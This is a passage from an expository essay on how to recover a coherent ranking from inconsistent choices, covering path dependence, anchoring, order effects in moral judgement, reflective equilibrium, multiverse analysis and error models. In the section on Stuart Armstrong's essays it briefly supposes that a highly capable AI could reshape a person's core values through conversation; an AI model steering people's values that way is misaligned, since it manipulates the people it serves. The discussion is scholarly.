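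The Cornell students did reconsider their choices twice within each session, but the second round was for conflicts that the first had left or created. In each round, they reviewed pairs of choices that differed between formats, then ranked any options that formed cycles. Averaged over both sessions, the students who returned had 9.9 inconsistent pairs to review in the first round and 6.8 in the second. Some of the pairs in the second round were ones they had decided to leave alone, but revising a choice can also create a new conflict. For example, if a student ranks options to remove a cycle in one format, the ranking may reverse a choice that matched the one she made in another format. Going through the steps in a different order might have led her to a different ranking, an example of path dependence.

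There is also some evidence that people use the principles to settle choices they found difficult. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote that the gambles on which they had broken the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that they had switched all those choices to what the rule would pick. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that people may adopt a principle because it helps them decide. That is a sensible way to use a principle, but it means that the person may have had no settled preference before the researcher showed them the rule. In that case, the revised choice is a new decision rather than the discovery of an old preference.

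This is a particular problem for transitivity, because changing any one of the three answers in a cycle would satisfy it. The experiments present the rule in a way that treats the first two choices as fixed and the third as the one to correct, much as the adviser did with the candidate's answers about her contracts.

### Ana's own answer

Suppose the observer shows Ana her three majority answers: the walk over the book, the book over the film, and the film over the walk. He explains that they form a cycle and asks which she would like to give up. She might reply that her tastes change when she is tired, so there is nothing to correct. In the experiments, this would count as keeping the conflict, but it would be a good answer if the observer could find out whether she was tired before choosing an activity for her hour.

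If he can't, she must give up one of the three preferences. Her choice may depend on when he asks. If she is rested, she will probably give up preferring the film to the walk, and if she is tired, preferring the book to the film, since those preferences go against her ranking in each state. The observer would then have learned only whether she was rested or tired when he asked. If he asked her once in each state and she gave up the same preference both times, he would have better evidence that she meant it.

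He must also decide how much weight to give her answer. If he treats it as a verdict, it overrules up to 14 of her earlier choices, and the option that comes first depends entirely on which answer she gives up. He could instead treat it as one more choice and recalculate the margins as the Kemeny method does. The result then doesn't depend on what she says:

- If she gives up the walk over the book, the count for that pair becomes 14–7 and the margin 7.
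- If she gives up the book over the film, the count becomes 11–10 and the margin 1.
- If she gives up the film over the walk, the count becomes 12–9 and the margin 3.

In every case, the book's lead over the film is still the smallest margin, so the Kemeny ranking still puts the film first. Ana would have to choose the walk over the film three more times before the walk ranked first. The observer needs a reason to give this one answer more weight than the others. Whether a person's own revision deserves that weight is partly a philosophical question, but Ana can also give him a more ordinary reason by explaining why she made the choices she now wants to take back.

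Suppose she says, "When I'm tired, I forget how much better I feel after a walk." She is describing a mistake, and the observer can check her claim by asking how she feels after the walks she takes when tired. If she is right, he has grounds to ignore all her tired choices that involved a walk, not only those between the walk and the film. Her rested choices then favour the walk over the book by 8–2 and over the film by 6–4. Her choices between the book and the film still count, whether she was tired or rested, and they favour the book by 11–9. This removes the cycle and leaves the ranking walk, book, film.

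She might equally say, "When I'm rested, I pick books because I think I ought to read more, and then I don't enjoy them." If that is true, the observer should ignore her rested choices that involved a book. When tired, she chose the walk over the book 6–4 and the film over the book 7–3. Across all her choices between the film and the walk, rested and tired, she chose the film 12–8, so her ranking is now film, walk, book.

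Either explanation gives the observer information that wasn't in the 60 choices and leads to a coherent ranking without anyone having to decide which answer to discard. Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised their choices or left them alone, and an observer who wanted to use Ana's revisions would need to ask her too. If she can only say that he asked her to pick one, he has no reason to give her answer more weight than any of the other 60.

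## How the order of questions changes the result

Most of the repairs so far start from a complete record of choices. In practice an observer often asks one question at a time and skips any question that earlier answers seem to settle. The dean's candidate met an adviser who worked like this, and he could lead her to any of the three jobs. His method amounts to a rule:

1. Ask about a pair of options.
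2. If the answers accepted so far already settle the pair by transitivity, record what they imply, whatever the person says.
3. Otherwise, accept her answer and move on to the next pair.

### Ana, one question at a time

Suppose Ana answers each question with her pooled majority: the walk over the book, the book over the film, and the film over the walk. Any two of these answers imply the opposite of the third, so the rule always overrides her last answer. The three questions can come in six orders, and each pair comes last in two of them.

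| Pair asked last | Answers accepted | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Walk or film | Walk over book, book over film | Walk, book, film |
| Walk or book | Book over film, film over walk | Book, film, walk |
| Book or film | Film over walk, walk over book | Film, walk, book |

Each activity ranks first under two of the six question orders. If the observer happens to ask her to choose between the walk and the book last, he overrides her clearest preference, which she expressed 14 times out of 20.

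With more options, the rule can produce a ranking exactly when the person prefers each option in it to the one directly below. The observer can reach such a ranking by asking about the neighbouring pairs first. He can't reach any other, because a chain of answers that settles the order of two options also places another option between them, so the order of two neighbours must come from the person's own answer. If someone tossed a coin to answer all 45 questions about ten options, the rule could on average produce about 7,000 different rankings, depending on the order of the questions.

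Starting with the clearest preference makes the order less arbitrary. Ana's largest margin is 8, for the walk over the book, and the next is 4, for the film over the walk. Together these preferences rank the film first, the walk second and the book third, which is also the Kemeny ranking. Voting theorists call this method ranked pairs, and with more than three options it can disagree with Kemeny.

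### List's conditions for order to matter

The philosopher Christian List studied the same rule for connected questions of any kind in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002 working paper, published as an article in 2004), where he calls it "priority to the past". The person begins with a disposition on each proposition, which is the verdict she would give if she considered it alone. She then takes the propositions in some order and follows her disposition on each, unless what she has already accepted settles the matter.

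List's example is a man who is inclined to accept all of the following:

- Young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
- If so, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces crime among young people.
- If so, it is justifiable.
- Compulsory national service is justifiable.

If he starts with the two claims about freedom, he must conclude that national service is not justifiable. He can still accept that it reduces crime, but must then deny that this would justify it. If he starts with the two claims about crime, he concludes that national service is justifiable and ends up denying that young people should be free to decide. His inferences are valid in both cases.

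List proves that one order of questions leads a person to accept a proposition and another leads her to reject it exactly when her dispositions contain two sets, each consistent by itself, of which one implies the proposition and the other its negation. The observer can ask about either set first. Because that set is consistent, the person accepts all of it and must then accept what it implies. If all her dispositions were consistent with one another, different orders could never lead to contradictory conclusions.

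Ana meets this condition when the observer pools her rested and tired choices. One set contains "film over walk", and the other contains "walk over book" and "book over film". Her majority choices are consistent both when she is rested and when she is tired, so the order of questions would make no difference if the observer always questioned her in the same state.

Order can also matter, though less severely, for people who never contradict themselves. Suppose someone prefers the walk to the book and the book to the film, but has no view about the walk and the film when she considers only those two. If the observer asks about that pair last, the rule records that she prefers the walk to the film. If he asks about it first, it records nothing. List proves that order changes the result for consistent people exactly when they fail to accept something their other views imply.

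The adviser's rule also assumes transitivity, whereas List's model would treat it as another proposition to accept or reject. If Ana considered her three preferences first and transitivity last, she would follow the rule by keeping the cycle and rejecting transitivity, as some participants did in the experiments on revising choices.

A group can have this problem even if each of its members is consistent. In List's example, three ministers each want to raise spending on a different two of education, health and defence. All three oppose higher taxes and agree that raising all three budgets would require them. A majority favours each increase, so the government either drops one of them or raises taxes against everyone's wishes, depending on which vote comes last. List also proves that any method of combining members' views that counts all members equally and settles every question will have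 this problem for some sets of views.

When order matters, whoever sets it has power over the result, and the person answering may have a reason to lie. Suppose Ana knows that the observer will ask about the walk and the book, then the book and the film, then the walk and the film. Truthful answers put the walk first. If she wants the film to win, she can falsely say she prefers the film to the book. The first two answers then leave the third question open, and she can truthfully answer "film".

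### When the order changes the answers themselves

List assumes that a person's dispositions stay the same whatever order the questions come in. Psychologists have found that earlier questions can also change what people say later.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, such as a cordless keyboard and a box of chocolates. Students first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

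Ariely and colleagues explain this pattern with a process much like the sequential rule. A student may have no exact price in mind for an ordinary wine, only a range, say from $5 to $30. If asked whether she would pay $25, she could answer either way. But if she says yes, she must value the better wine at more than $25 to be consistent. Her later answers follow sensibly from a first answer that was arbitrary.

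Another experiment tested the order of questions. Ninety students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard an unpleasant high-pitched noise and said how much they would want to be paid to hear it again for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Half priced the shortest duration first, and half priced the longest first.

| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
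|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, so each group's answers look reasonable. But the first group wanted more for 300 seconds than the second group wanted for 600.

Ariely and colleagues compared the influence of early and late questions in an experiment with 44 MIT students. The students heard three different but similarly unpleasant noises. Before pricing each one, they considered a suggested payment of 10, 50 or 90 cents. Some saw the suggestions in rising order and others in falling order. For the third noise, when everyone had seen all three suggestions, students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63. This was despite the first group having just considered 90 cents and the second group 10.

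These results are less worrying for someone who needs only a ranking of people's preferences than for someone who needs to know how strong those preferences are. When the 90 students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus, the order of the lengths and the starting price made no detectable difference. But the strength of people's preferences shifted even in an experiment that didn't involve money, where people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would listen to it for 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those who had first considered three minutes would listen for 162 seconds.

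The results also make coherent answers weaker evidence of an underlying preference. As Ariely and colleagues point out, someone who remembered all her earlier choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if her first choice had been arbitrary.

### How well the anchoring results have held up

Later studies found weaker effects. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, reran one of the noise experiments, in which the original team had suggested either 10 or 50 cents. The higher suggestion raised prices by about 29 per cent. This increase was roughly half the original effect and could easily have arisen by chance.

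In the Data Colada blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied that the new data were too noisy to count as a failed replication. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low suggested price to reduce them. The data were consistent with a larger effect than the original when the effect was measured as a percentage. When it was measured against the spread of the answers, they were consistent with anything from no effect to a fairly large one, though not one as large as the original estimate.

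The wider literature suggests that anchors do affect preferences, but less than it first appeared. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe earlier findings on preferences as inconsistent, whereas anchors have robust effects on classic tasks such as estimating a factual quantity. Maniadis's meta-analysis of 53 studies of prices found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies. Effects were smaller when people were selling instead of buying. They were larger when the anchor was not random, which suggests that part of the effect may come from people taking the suggested price as information, which would be reasonable. The evidence that the first anchor outweighs later ones comes from a single small experiment.

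### Moral cases and the principles people draw from them

Order also affects moral judgements. In two well-known cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. In one, a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Many people accept flipping the switch but reject pushing the man. Some philosophers justify this difference with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect.

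Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented cases like these in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. People who first considered pushing the man were more likely to judge the two cases alike. Order affected the philosophers about as much as the other groups.

Participants then said whether they accepted the related general principles. The order of the cases substantially affected the philosophers' answers, even though many of them must have known both the cases and the principles. This matters for any repair that uses a person's principles to settle her conflicting judgements. If she endorses the doctrine of double effect because she saw the switch case first, using it to correct her other judgements will extend the effect of that order to cases she has not yet considered.

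Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether more careful thought reduces order effects by making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to consider different versions of the case. These measures did not reduce the effects, and neither did familiarity with the trolley problem or philosophers' self-reported expertise on the issue. The delay was short, so the study doesn't rule out that longer thought would help.

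### Reflection as a search that stops

When people reflect at length, they revise earlier judgements as well as later ones. Philosophers call the end of this process reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's judgements about cases fit her general principles and she sees no reason to change either. Reflection of this kind continues until no conflicts remain, but it can still end with different judgements and principles.

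Suppose Ana starts with the ranking walk, film, book. She compares neighbours in the ranking and swaps them if most of her choices favour the swap. If she looks at the top pair first, she swaps them because she chose the film over the walk 12 times out of 20, which gives film, walk, book. If she looks at the bottom pair first, she swaps them because she chose the book over the film 11 times out of 20, which gives walk, book, film. She stops at either ranking because her choices don't favour swapping any more neighbours. The second ranking contradicts two more of her choices than the first, but its remaining conflict is between the walk and the film, which she no longer compares because they aren't next to each other.

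This procedure can stop at the same three rankings that the sequential rule could produce, because both require only that each option beat the one directly below it. So going back over earlier answers doesn't help Ana if she compares only neighbouring options.

Reflection might also never stop. If Ana asks only whether another activity would be better than the one she has in mind, she moves from the walk to the film, then to the book, then back to the walk.

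In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a person stops reflecting when her morality, judged by its own standards, needs no further change. This test doesn't refer to the values she started with, and he thinks many different end points can pass it.

Errors make this worse. Armstrong gives the example of someone trying to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom. Balancing the two is hard, and giving up either one removes the conflict. If she gives one up by mistake at any stage, she may reach a stable position where nothing reminds her of what she lost.

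A reader of the essay suggested requiring that reflection never make a person's morality simpler, and Armstrong replied that he had once proposed something similar. Another reader objected that simplification is sometimes an improvement. Someone who applies different moral rules to people of different races would have a simpler and more consistent morality if they dropped the distinction, and few of us would call that a loss.

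### How far a local rule can drift

In a second essay, *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, Armstrong calls a stopping rule local if it depends only on the situation at the end, not on the starting point or the path. He argues that a process with a local stopping rule can drift without limit, even if the pressure at each step is slight.

He illustrates this with a game for two players. Each names a whole number, say from 0 to 100, and both begin at 100. The player with the lower number receives a bonus of two euros, and they take turns to change their numbers until neither wants to. Armstrong's wording leaves some doubt about what the other player receives, but the game runs as he describes if both payments are based on the lower number:

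- At the start, both players receive 100 euros.
- One drops to 99 and receives 101 euros, which leaves the other with 99.
- The other drops to 98 and receives 100 euros, which leaves the first with 98.
- They continue until one stands at 0 and the other at 1.

Each move earns the player who makes it one euro, and at the end one player receives two euros and the other receives nothing. Neither can do better by changing their own number, so they stop. With a larger range they would lose more.

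The game shows that a local stopping rule doesn't limit drift, but it doesn't show that reflection tends to drift far. The players lose their money because they compete, and each move, at least after the first, costs the other player more than it gains the mover. A single person reflecting isn't necessarily in that position, although someone like Ana, whose rested and tired selves keep undoing each other's decisions, might be. The Cornell students' revisions showed no systematic drift in risk aversion, though each session allowed only two rounds.

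A reader of the second essay raised a different objection. Armstrong's examples of drift include people who have sunk into a contented stupor and don't want to wake from it. The reader argued that we object to this future because we don't want it, and would object just as much if it were unstable. Armstrong replied that a good destination should seem at least acceptable to us now. That requires a link to present values, which a local rule lacks.

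### Penalising distance from the start

Armstrong therefore proposes penalizing reflection for moving too far from its starting point. In the number game, a charge of two euros for every unit below 100 would be enough to deter the first move, which would gain one euro and cost two.

He is more doubtful about restricting the methods of persuasion, for example by allowing an AI to influence people only through relaxed conversation. Nobody has defined "relaxed conversation" precisely, and a very capable AI might be able to change a person's core values through conversation alone. He also thinks that preventing an AI from steering the process would only replace a directed path with a random walk.

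The penalty needs a measure of distance. Armstrong admits that the starting point is poorly defined, but thinks we can still tell that some values are further from it than others. A world devoted to making paperclips is very far from human values, and one in which recognisable people do recognisable things is much closer. Kaj Sotala commented on the essay that he would not mind if his descendants lost his love of literature and nature, as long as they were happy and suffered little. Values could therefore move far from his without the result being bad, if the only things lost were ones he was willing to give up. Another commenter observed that an arbitrary measure will give arbitrary results.

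Armstrong suggested measuring the distance from one utility function to another by how much utility someone would lose, according to the first, by maximising the second. Ana's utilities for the walk, the book and the film were 3, 2 and 1 when she was rested, and 2, 1 and 3 when she was tired. Maximising her tired utilities means choosing the film, which is worth 1 to her when she is rested, while the walk is worth 3, so the distance from rested to tired is 2. Maximising her rested utilities means choosing the walk, which is worth 2 to her when she is tired, while the film is worth 3, so the distance from tired to rested is 1.

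Armstrong acknowledges that his measure gives different distances in the two directions, and that the direct distance between two sets of utilities can exceed the sum of the steps between them. Suppose Ana starts with her rested utilities and comes to value the book at 3, the film at 2.9 and the walk at 0, a distance of 1. She then comes to like the film slightly more than the book, a further distance of 0.1. But the distance from start to end is 2, because she has gone from choosing the walk to choosing the film. An observer who checked only the individual steps would underestimate how far she had moved.

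The measure also depends on the scale of the utilities, which Ana's choices between pairs don't determine, and on which options are available. Without the film, she would choose the walk in both states and the distance would be zero.

The Kemeny method avoids utilities. It measures a ranking's distance from Ana's original choices by counting how many of them the ranking contradicts, then picks the ranking with the smallest distance. Counting swaps instead can put a different activity first, as it did once her choices from all three activities were included. Choosing a measure of distance therefore means choosing between repairs, which Ana's reflection was supposed to help her do.

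### Simulating reflection

Philosophers have begun to test these ideas with computer models. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a person by a set of commitments, meaning sentences that she accepts or rejects, and a theory consisting of a few principles. The model scores each combination of the two on three counts:

- how well the theory's implications match her current commitments
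- how much the theory covers with few principles
- how faithful her current commitments are to the ones she started with

The third is a penalty for distance from the initial commitments. Dropping or reversing one lowers the score, but adding a new one does not. The model finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and so on until neither changes. Like Ana's reflection, this process can stop before reaching the best combination, because getting there would require changing the theory and the commitments at once.

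In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used a model of this kind to ask whether people who begin with different views end up in agreement. The simulated people did not all reach the same position, but they agreed more at the end than at the beginning. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium allows several positions to be justified, but not every position. The simulations use small, artificial sets of sentences, and the amount of agreement may depend on how the modeller weights the three parts of the score. For example, a heavier weight on faithfulness should keep people with different starting points further apart.

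## How far the repairs disagree on real data

Freivogel's simulated people began with different commitments and ended closer together without fully agreeing. Repairs raise a similar question, because they begin with the same choices and may or may not end with the same ranking. The two football rankings that fitted the regular season equally well made identical playoff predictions for 1992 and very different ones for 1999, and nobody could have known which to expect without producing both. An analyst who wants to know whether the choice of repair matters for her data can do something similar:

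1. Decide which repairs are defensible, ideally before seeing what any of them recommends.
2. Run them all and write down each ranking.
3. Mark the comparisons on which every ranking agrees.
4. Where the rankings disagree, work out how much the person would lose if the analyst acted on one and another was right.

Psychologists and statisticians call this kind of exercise a multiverse analysis. A researcher analysing an experiment makes many decisions, such as which participants to exclude and how to group their ages. If there are three reasonable ways to do the first and two to do the second, she could run six analyses. Readers who see only one can't tell whether the other five would have given the same answer. In a multiverse analysis, she runs and reports all six, so if the conclusion changes, readers can see which decision it depends on. The method's weakness is that a researcher who decides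 which options are reasonable after seeing the results can choose ones that agree.

### A multiverse for Ana

Ana's observer mainly has to decide whether to use all her choices, only the rested ones or only the tired ones, and whether to use the Kemeny method or least squares. That makes six analyses, but the two methods agree when he uses only one state, so the table needs four rows. Its last three columns show how many places below first each activity falls, a rough measure of what Ana would lose by getting that activity if that row's ranking were right.

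| Choices used | Method | Ranking | Walk | Book | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | Kemeny | Film, walk, book | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All 60 | Least squares | Walk, film, book | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rested only | Either | Walk, book, film | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tired only | Either | Film, walk, book | 1 | 2 | 0 |

All four rankings put the walk above the book, so the observer can rule out the book whenever a walk is available. Two rank the walk first and two rank the film first.

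The book comes first only if the observer keeps just her three majority answers and breaks the resulting tie in its favour, or if he follows the adviser's rule and asks about the walk and the book last. Both routes lead to the ranking book, film, walk, which contradicts 31 of her 60 choices. The reverse ranking contradicts only 29, so an observer who has the counts has a good reason to exclude the book-first ranking, while one who recorded only the three majority answers does not.

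The even split doesn't mean that the walk and the film are equally likely to be right. If the observer had added the geometric mean, the eigenvector method, the Bradley–Terry model and the Borda count, the walk would have led six to two. If he had instead added the swaps index, the Houtman–Maks rule for all 60 choices and ranked pairs, the film would have led five to two. Many of these methods are similar, so the count depends mostly on which group of similar methods the observer knows best.

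By rank, the walk is the safer choice because it is never lower than second, while the film is last in her rested ranking. But ranks don't show how strongly she preferred one activity to another. When tired, she chose the film over the walk 8 times out of 10, and when rested, she chose the walk over the film only 6 times out of 10. If those are the only two activities available, taking her for a walk when she is tired seems the worse mistake.

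The two mistakes are about equally bad if her choices against the book are also counted. When rested, she passed over the film in 14 of the 20 choices that included it and the walk in 6 of 20, a difference of 8. When tired, she passed over the walk 12 times and the film 5 times, a difference of 7. The multiverse should therefore also include different ways of measuring the loss.

### Comparisons of inconsistency scores

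Most published comparisons measure how inconsistent people are rather than what they prefer. Suppose the candidate from the money pump answers in a circle all 20 times. Her best rankings contradict 20 of her 60 answers, so her swaps index is 0.33, compared with 0.42 for Ana. She counts as more consistent than Ana, yet three rankings tie as her best, while Ana has a single best ranking.

Apesteguia and Ballester tested their swaps index on an experiment that Harbaugh, Krause and Berry published in 2001. Its participants were 31 seven-year-olds, 42 eleven-year-olds and 55 adults aged 21, who each chose from 11 menus of different quantities of two goods. Seventy of the 128 made coherent choices. Among the other 58, the swaps index and the Houtman–Maks score ranked people's consistency almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between the swaps index and Afriat's index,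 which depends on budgets, was only 0.51.

Counting removals and using the swaps index could still rank individual participants differently. One participant's choices became coherent after two were removed, but those two were serious lapses, and by the swaps index this participant was among the least consistent. Another needed three choices removed, all mild lapses, and had a lower swaps index.

Apesteguia and Ballester don't report whether the two rules recovered the same rankings, but we can work out part of the answer from the scores. Each choice a ranking contradicts requires at least one swap, so a ranking always has at least as many swaps as contradicted choices. If a participant's two scores are equal, the ranking with the fewest swaps must therefore also be a best ranking under the Houtman–Maks rule. The scores are equal for 45 of the 58 inconsistent participants, and the rules may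 favour different rankings for the other 13. So if the analyst uses swaps to break any Houtman–Maks ties, the choice between the rules matters for at most about one in ten of all participants. This is reassuring, but the two rules are similar, and the calculation doesn't cover least squares or any repair that uses contexts.

They do compare rankings in the invented example of Ben, including those from a third method, Hiroki Nishimura's transitive core. The transitive core ranks one option above another if the first does at least as well as the second against every option, regardless of how often each choice occurred. It ranks the book above the walk for Ben, although he chose the walk on 49 of the 50 occasions when he could have had either. They don't estimate how many real people resemble Ben.

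Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency*, studied 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Each customer made 22 decisions about how to divide tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The researchers also had two years of records of the same customers' meat and vegetable purchases. They calculated four consistency scores, including Afriat's index and the Houtman–Maks score, for both the experiment and the supermarket purchases.

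The four scores largely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.81. But customers who were more consistent in the experiment were not more consistent in the supermarket, whichever score the researchers used. Average consistency was nearly the same in the two settings. On Afriat's index, removing all the contradictions required cutting budgets by an average of 5.9 per cent in the experiment and 5.4 per cent in the supermarket. Even within the supermarket, scores for different foods or different years were only weakly related.

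Chen and colleagues compared only scores, so their results don't show whether different methods would have recovered different preferences. The results do suggest that a person who is consistent in one setting may not be consistent in another, so an analyst should run the comparison on the kind of choices she intends to act on.

They also tested whether people's choices were more consistent than chance. For each customer, they kept the budgets fixed, shuffled how she had divided them, and repeated this 10,000 times, counting how often the shuffled choices scored better than the real ones. By the usual 5 per cent standard, 77 per cent of the customers beat chance in the experiment, compared with 23 per cent in the supermarket. A customer can therefore score well with choices that are no more consistent than shuffled ones.

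We can do a similar check on Ana. If someone answered all 60 questions by tossing a coin, the best of the six rankings would contradict only about 25 answers on average, because it always fits some of the noise. Ana's best ranking also contradicts 25. But within each state she does better than a coin, which would average between 11 and 12 contradictions in 30 answers. Her rested ranking contradicts 8 of 30 choices and her tired ranking contradicts 9 of 30. Pooling the two states hides most of the pattern in her choices, which is a reason to trust the last two rows of her table more than the first two.

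Scores that are highly correlated can also disagree about particular people. Ribeiro's *Comparative Rationality* proposes a strict test for comparing two people who chose from the same menus. Alice is at least as rational as Bob if her choices are coherent on every set of menus on which his are. The test can't rank every pair of people, but it does give a clear ranking when one person's violations include all of the other's. In data from an experiment in Paris, existing scores disagreed with at least 20 per cent of the comparisons the test could make.

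### Comparisons of recovered preferences

Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, compared the preferences themselves. They studied choices between portfolios that pay different amounts depending on which of two equally likely events happens. They assumed that a person values a portfolio by the formula

U = γ × w(larger payoff) + (1 − γ) × w(smaller payoff)

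where w converts money into utility. If γ is below one half, the person gives extra weight to the worse outcome, and if it is above one half, she gives extra weight to the better one. The researchers fitted γ and the shape of w to each person's choices in two ways. Least squares picks the values whose predicted portfolios lie closest to the ones she chose. The money metric method picks the values that need the smallest budget cuts to remove conflicts between the formula and her choices.

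Halevy and colleagues prove that the money metric misfit has two parts. One is Varian's index, which measures the person's own inconsistency and would remain whatever utility function the analyst used. The rest comes from the formula the analyst chose for the utility function. In data from an earlier experiment, one perfectly consistent participant had a total misfit of 0.132, while an inconsistent participant, with a Varian index of 0.029, had a total misfit of only 0.056. The formula described the inconsistent participant better, so an analyst who used the total to measure inconsistency would have wrongly judged that participant the more consistent of the two.

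In the same data, when the least squares estimates gave extra weight to the worse outcome, the money metric estimates usually did too. When the least squares estimates gave extra weight to the better outcome, the money metric estimates had no clear relation to them. So for some people, the two methods' estimates differed even on whether the person sought or avoided variation in payoffs.

To see which method did better, Halevy and colleagues asked 203 students at the University of British Columbia to make 22 portfolio choices. Software then used each method to fit a utility function to each student's choices. It also built nine new pairs of portfolios, one safe and one risky, so that the two functions made opposite predictions about which portfolio in each pair the student would prefer.

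The money metric function correctly predicted 986 of the 1,827 new choices, or 54 per cent, and least squares correctly predicted the other 46 per cent. The gap is small but too large to be chance. It was wider among the 29 students who, by both methods' estimates, gave extra weight to the better outcome. For them, the money metric function was right 62.5 per cent of the time.

For 103 individual students, one of the two functions predicted at least seven of the nine choices. Guessing would produce about 37 such students. The money metric function did better for 61 of the 103 and least squares for 42. An analyst who used the money metric function for everyone because it did better on average would have used the clearly worse one for those 42 students.

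Because the researchers built every pair to separate the two functions, the experiment doesn't show how often the methods disagree about ordinary choices. A function can also predict well by reproducing a mistake that the person makes repeatedly. Still, the design is useful beyond portfolios, and Halevy and Zrill (2016) present it in *Parametric Recovery Methods* as a general way to compare recovery methods. An analyst whose repairs disagree can ask the person more questions about the disputed options.

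Two further studies suggest that the disagreements are often small. Zrill (2024), in *(Non-)Parametric Recoverability of Preferences and Choice Prediction*, compared a popular formula for choices under risk with bounds on people's preferences that don't depend on any formula. The formula predicted almost as well as the bounds, which served as an approximate upper limit on how well any method could predict. Bouacida and Martin, in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied two methods of welfare analysis that assume no model of choice to standard laboratory and field data, and found that the methods usually left little ambiguity about which option to select. Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which also assumes no model, ranks nothing for Ana, but she answered each question 20 times and so had many more chances to contradict herself.

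None of these studies applies the main kinds of repair to the same people's choices and counts how often the top option changes. Those repairs are overruling the fewest choices, fitting scores, restricting the analysis to one context, and having people revise their own choices. The Cornell students' data might allow such a test, since they include both original and revised choices. A researcher could apply the other repairs to the original choices and see which came closest to the rankings the students settled on. Without such a comparison, we don't know how typical Ana's contested first place is.

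### Reporting a contested ranking

When repairs disagree, the analyst should report the comparisons on which they agree separately from those on which they differ, instead of publishing a single ranking with a footnote. She can also keep a set of utility functions, one for each defensible repair, without choosing among them. With many options, she should list the top choice under each repair as well as the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, because two rankings of ten options can agree on 44 of the 45 pairs and still put different options first.

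The report should also say how well the best ranking fits. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest that a low swaps index makes the swaps preference more credible, and that a high one is a reason for caution. When the index is high, the analyst might draw conclusions only about options where the violations are mild, or use a specific model of how the person departs from her preferences. Ana's index of 0.42 is high, since no set of choices between pairs can score above 0.5.

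Knowing the share of Ana's free hours in which she is rested would settle the dispute, if the observer is willing to weight her two states by how often they occur. The Kemeny method and least squares put different activities first only when that share is between 47 and 56 per cent, so a few weeks of notes on when she is tired might be enough to show that the choice between them makes no difference to her.

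## Whether any one repair has a better claim

Notes on how often Ana is tired would settle her hour only for an observer who already agrees to weight her two states by how often they occur. An observer who thinks she judges badly when tired would ignore the notes. To prefer one repair to another, an analyst needs a reason from outside the 60 choices. People have offered five kinds of reason: a repair might recover a true preference hidden under mistakes, follow from attractive axioms, give the simplest explanation of the person's behaviour, respect what she wants her preferences to be, or match what she would want after ideal reflection.

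### A true preference under the mistakes

If Ana has one true ranking and sometimes fails to follow it, an error model gives the probability of her 60 choices under each possible ranking. The analyst can then pick the ranking that makes those choices most probable.

In the simplest error model, every choice has the same chance e of being a mistake, with e below one half. If a ranking contradicts k of Ana's choices, the probability of all 60 is

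(1 − e)^(60 − k) × e^k

Each extra contradiction replaces a factor of 1 − e with the smaller factor e, so the most probable ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest choices, whatever the value of e. For Ana this is film, walk, book, which agrees with 35 of her 60 choices. Anyone who thinks her mistakes are equally likely in every choice has a sound reason to use the Kemeny method, but other assumptions support other methods.

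| Assumption about Ana's mistakes | Most probable true ranking |
|---|---|
| Every choice is equally likely to be a mistake | Film, walk, book |
| Mistakes are more common between options she likes about equally (Bradley–Terry) | Walk, film, book |
| Tiredness distorts her choices | Walk, book, film |
| Being rested distorts her choices | Film, walk, book |

The pooled counts barely distinguish the first two assumptions. At the best-fitting values, her choices are about 1.4 times as probable under equal slips as under the Bradley–Terry model, and only 2.3 times as probable as if she had tossed a coin for every answer. The best-fitting error rate under equal slips is five in twelve. At that rate, an analyst who initially thought all six rankings equally likely would now give the ranking film, walk, book a probability of about one half.

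The swaps index has broader support in the recovery theorem from Apesteguia and Ballester that failed to cover Ben. Its condition is that the person picks the better of any two options more often than the worse, counting every menu that contains both. The proof works by exchanging neighbours:

1. Take any ranking other than the true one. Somewhere in it, two neighbouring options stand in the wrong order.
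2. Exchange them. This affects the count only for choices in which she took one of the two from a menu that contained both.
3. Each time she took the better option, the exchange saves a swap, and each time she took the worse one, it adds a swap. The total can't rise, because she took the better one more often.
4. Repeat until the true ranking appears. No other ranking can need fewer swaps.

If the data include every possible menu, the total falls at each step and the true ranking is the only winner. Apesteguia and Ballester show that three families of error models meet the condition:

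- In random utility models, the person adds a random amount to the value of each option and picks the highest total. The noise can be larger on some menus than on others.
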